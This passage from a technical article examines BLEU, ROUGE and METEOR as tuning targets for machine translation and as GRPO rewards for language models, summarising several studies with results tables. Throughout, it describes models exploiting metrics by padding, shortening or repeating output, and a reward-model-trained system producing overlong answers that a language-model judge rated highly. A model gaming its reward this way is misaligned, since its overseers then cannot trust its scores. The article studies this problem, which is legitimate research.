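Suppose the list for the committee sentence contains only the truncated and padded outputs. Tuning for BLEU favours weights that rank the truncated one first, because it has the higher BLEU score, while tuning for METEOR favours the padded one. One of the weights applies to the number of words, so the program can make all the system's translations longer or shorter by changing that weight alone.

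The formulas suggest what each target should encourage:

| Target | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE recall | Output as long as the limit allows | Surplus words cost nothing |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | Likely words in any order | The score ignores order |
| METEOR with a high weight on recall | Long output | Surplus words cost little |
| BLEU over a whole test set | About the right total length | Short output brings a penalty and long output loses precision |
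| Smoothed BLEU for each sentence | Slightly short output | Smoothing helps short texts more |

### Short translations from sentence-level BLEU

Minimum error rate training can handle only a small number of weights, but a later method, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), can handle thousands. It takes pairs of translations of the same sentence and learns weights that rank the higher-scoring one first. PRO needs a score for each sentence, so it uses BLEU with add-one smoothing.

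Nakov and colleagues tested several tuning methods on Arabic-English translation. The table shows output length divided by reference length on the tuning data, averaged over three runs. MIRA is another method that can handle many weights.

| Method | Version of BLEU | Four references | One reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum error rate training | Whole set | 0.997 | 1.005 |
| MIRA | Approximates the whole set | 1.006 | 1.002 |
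| MIRA | Each sentence, smoothed | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| PRO | Each sentence, smoothed | 0.981 | 0.958 |
| PRO | Approximates the whole set | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both PRO and MIRA produced short translations with the sentence-level score and translations of about the right length with the other score. The choice of score was therefore the main cause of the short translations, although PRO's shorter output suggests that its procedure also contributed.

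Smoothing is part of the explanation. One match out of four becomes 2/5, or 0.40, while five out of twenty becomes 6/21, or 0.29, so the shorter text gets a larger boost for the same precision. Smoothing doesn't change the brevity penalty to compensate. When Nakov and colleagues also added one word to the reference length in the penalty, PRO's length ratios rose to 0.988 and 0.987, and BLEU on the test data improved by 0.04 to 0.65 points.

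A sentence-level score also leaves out the total length of the output, so a long translation can't make up for a short one elsewhere. Going over the reference length only lowers precision.

The translations were too short, as predicted, but only by 2–5%. However, Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) note in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* that PRO can also produce extremely long translations.

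### A version of METEOR for tuning

Denkowski and Lavie tuned an Urdu-English system with four versions of METEOR 1.3. They had fitted one version to human rankings of translations, one to human adequacy ratings, and one to the amount of editing a translation needed. The fourth, made for tuning, weights precision and recall equally, and content and function words equally.

The table shows average results on news text. Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, as a percentage of the reference's length, so lower is better.

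| Tuning target | Weight on recall | BLEU | METEOR 1.2 | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR for rankings | 0.85 | 19.3 | 49.8 | 94.6 |
| METEOR for adequacy | 0.75 | 22.9 | 51.4 | 77.3 |
| METEOR for tuning | 0.50 | 24.9 | 51.3 | 69.5 |
| METEOR for editing effort | 0.40 | 25.2 | 50.9 | 66.7 |
| BLEU | – | 23.7 | 50.5 | 72.5 |
| TER | – | 25.4 | 48.6 | 59.7 |

As the METEOR versions put less weight on recall, BLEU rises and TER falls at every step. Training on the ranking version produced translations that needed almost one edit per reference word. Surplus words would have this effect, because an editor has to delete each one. However, the paper gives no output lengths, and the versions also differ in their other parameters.

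Denkowski and Lavie explain why a version of METEOR that agrees well with human rankings was a poor target for tuning. Developers had tuned most of the systems in those rankings to BLEU, which kept their translations to a reasonable length. A heavy weight on recall helped to separate these systems, and the light penalty for surplus words did little harm. When developers tuned a system to this version of METEOR instead, the system produced surplus words because they could raise recall with little penalty.

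Tuning to the balanced version of METEOR gave better scores than tuning to BLEU on every metric, for both news and weblogs. However, BLEU tuning was a weak baseline here because it worked unusually badly. On the news text, it gave a lower BLEU score than tuning to TER did. Denkowski and Lavie also had no human ratings of the tuned systems' output.

### The score as a reward

A neural network has far too many weights for minimum error rate training, but reinforcement learning can also use a score as the target. The model produces several outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers tried this with BLEU for years. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and lists unstable training and worse output among the problems.

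Recent experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The advantage depends only on how scores compare within the group, so BLEU scores of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 have the same effect as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. BLEU's low scores for good answers are therefore harmless if the better answers still score higher. But if all the answers are about equally good, the formula magnifies accidental differences in wording.

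Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, compared the metrics as rewards. They trained the same model to answer questions about audiobook recordings, changing only the reward:

| Reward | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
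| BLEU | 44.9 | 68.6 | 53.4 | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.8 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| ROUGE-2 | 37.8 | 68.6 | 54.2 | 65.3 | 58.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 38.0 | 68.7 | 53.8 | 65.4 | 59.3 |
| METEOR | 37.7 | 67.0 | 51.7 | 62.6 | 70.3 |

Each metric's score was highest when that metric was the reward. Training on METEOR gave the lowest BLEU and ROUGE scores of the five rewards, possibly because the answers were longer. Training on ROUGE gave low METEOR and BLEU scores, as shorter answers would. BLEU penalizes answers that are too long or too short, and training on it came close to the best result on every other metric. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so this explanation is unconfirmed, and without human ratings the higher scores don't prove that the answers improved.

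Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, did collect human ratings. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which could already follow instructions, to write longer answers. One of the rewards was ROUGE-L. Another came from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which one they would prefer. A third came from PrefBERT, the paper's own small network for comparing an answer with a reference. GPT-4 and four of the paper's authors rated the answers from 1 to 5:

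| Training | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Repeated bigrams | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 4.7% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 8.6% | 182 |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 4.2% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 4.3% | 258 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.59 | 1.93 | 8.3% | 146 |

Training on ROUGE-L nearly doubled repetition, which is consistent with a formula that has no special penalty for repeated words. But supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference answers, led to almost as much repetition, so the references may have contributed. They included Reddit answers and the output of an older language model.

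The evidence on quality is mixed. GPT-4 rated the ROUGE-L model below its starting point, while the human ratings rose slightly. The reward model was a worse target by the human ratings because it led the system to write very long answers, but GPT-4 rated those answers highest in the table. A trained reward can therefore fail as badly as an overlap score, and a language-model judge may not detect the failure.

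### BLEU's agreement with chat users

Chang and colleagues report the strongest evidence in favour of BLEU as a reward. They first tested whether it could predict which of two chatbot answers a user had preferred. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They used 889 pairs, with no ties, and had other language models write the references:

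| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The latest version of the paper still gives both figures for the larger reward model. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU is close to the reward models whichever figure is right.

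One prompt asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and required the answer in JSON, a structured data format. Two answers correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON. Compared with a reference in JSON, that answer scored 8.7 out of 100 on BLEU, and the other scored 2.7. Both scores are very low, but the better answer scored higher, and GRPO, the training method, uses only the differences between scores.

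BLEU's two components, n-gram precision and the brevity penalty, each achieved much lower agreement alone than together, so BLEU wasn't simply favouring longer answers.

Across the models that wrote the references, agreement tended to fall as the difference in length between references and answers grew (correlation −0.78). A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose references were 1.6 times as long as the answers, gave more than 72% agreement. One from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose references were 4.5 times as long, gave 69.5%.

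Chang and colleagues suggest that many unmatched n-grams hide the useful differences. Another possible explanation is the brevity penalty. If a reference is 4.5 times as long as an answer, making the answer 10% longer raises the penalty factor by 50%. If the reference is 1.6 times as long, the same change raises it by only 16%. With very long references, BLEU therefore comes close to ranking answers by length.

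BLEU agreed poorly with users on mathematics and reasoning, probably because people can write the same mathematics in many ways. The paper didn't test BLEU as a reward for training on mathematics.

### Training language models on BLEU

For the training experiments, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly for writing tasks. They kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People had written nearly half of the references in the larger collection, and language models had written the rest. The table shows average scores on four tests of instruction following, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

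| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own instruction-trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

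Training with BLEU as the reward came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama. BLEU can also score an answer up to 48 times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. A random reward hardly helped one Qwen model and made the other worse, so the improvement came from the information in BLEU.

BLEU's advantage as a reward over supervised fine-tuning is less certain. One pass through the data takes 1,250 steps with GRPO but far fewer with fine-tuning. When Chang and colleagues gave both methods 1,250 steps, fine-tuning beat BLEU on both Qwen models. They note that no comparison is strictly fair, because a step involves different work in each method. Still, a researcher who already has good references should try longer fine-tuning before choosing reinforcement learning with BLEU.

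Two of the paper's authors also compared answers from the larger Qwen model after GRPO training with BLEU and with the reward model. Across 120 cases, the first judged the BLEU-trained answer better or equally good in 67.5%, and the second in 52.5%. The second annotator therefore preferred the reward model's answer in 47.5% of cases, and if more than 5% were ties, preferred it more often than BLEU's. The result suggests similar quality but doesn't establish equality.

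The BLEU-trained model's answers didn't have the faults that BLEU's formula would suggest. On creative tasks, where one reference can't represent all the good answers, the model scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the version trained with a reward model. An automatic fact-checker scored the BLEU-trained model higher than the reward-model version on two of three question sets and almost the same on the third. BLEU doesn't check facts, but it can reward a model for including facts from a good reference. The BLEU-trained model's repetition rate was 15.5%, compared with 13.2% for the reward-model version and 20.1% after one pass of fine-tuning.

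The model started 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contained this word, so using it would not have raised BLEU much. The version trained with a reward model often used "Sure!" in a similar way, so both openers probably came from the original Qwen model.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, later tested the released BLEU-trained models on chat and creative writing. The Qwen model averaged 19.7, against 30.3 for a model they trained from the same starting point with a reward model and no written reasoning. For Llama, the averages were 11.6 and 19.3. These gaps are much larger than those Chang and colleagues found, but the training prompts also differed, so the reward may not be the only cause.

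BLEU has also become a baseline for other rewards computed from references. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares its method with BLEU, a reward model and random numbers.

### Why the results differ from earlier failures

Chang and colleagues attribute their success to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Their experiments provide the most evidence about the references. Using the 1,000 prompts with the lowest BLEU scores, they trained the larger Qwen model with references from different sources:

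| References | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Training with references written by Gemini barely raised the starting score of 34.3, even though Gemini was one of the strongest models. Its references averaged 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512. Llama's references worked nearly as well as Claude's, although Llama is a much weaker model. A suitable length may therefore matter more than the strength of the model that wrote the references.

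Good agreement with users didn't guarantee good training either. The correlation between agreement and training quality was 0.34 across the five models that wrote references, but five data points are very weak evidence.

The choice of prompts mattered as much as the references. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores gave 45.3, training on random prompts gave 40.7, and training on the prompts with the highest initial scores gave 33.4, which was below the starting model. A low initial score may mean that the model isn't yet answering in the right form, which a reference can teach it.

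This could also explain the disagreement with Li and colleagues. Their models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they had less to learn from matching a reference. Chang and colleagues started from models without that training, except for Llama, which had a little. Even after training on BLEU, their models scored well below the developers' own instruction-trained versions. The two studies also used different metrics and references, so no experiment isolates the effect of the earlier instruction training.

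A strong starting model is plausibly important, but this is largely untested. BLEU training added 10.3 points to the larger Qwen model and only 3.7 to the smaller one. Llama needed supervised fine-tuning first and then gained 3.1 points. The three models differ in many ways, so these results can't show which difference mattered.

GRPO may help by keeping the model close to its starting point. It usually includes a penalty for moving too far away, and training became unstable when Elmakies and colleagues removed the penalty. Chang and colleagues didn't compare GRPO with the older algorithms on the same task.

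Short training is another possible reason, since a model may need more training before it learns to exploit a metric. When the training data increased from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts, the BLEU-trained model's score fell from 45.3 to 44.6, while the reward-model version's score rose from 44.1 to 45.9. These differences are small enough to be chance, but could also be an early sign that further training on BLEU no longer improves the answers. A much longer run, with human ratings at several stages, would show whether quality eventually falls while BLEU keeps rising.
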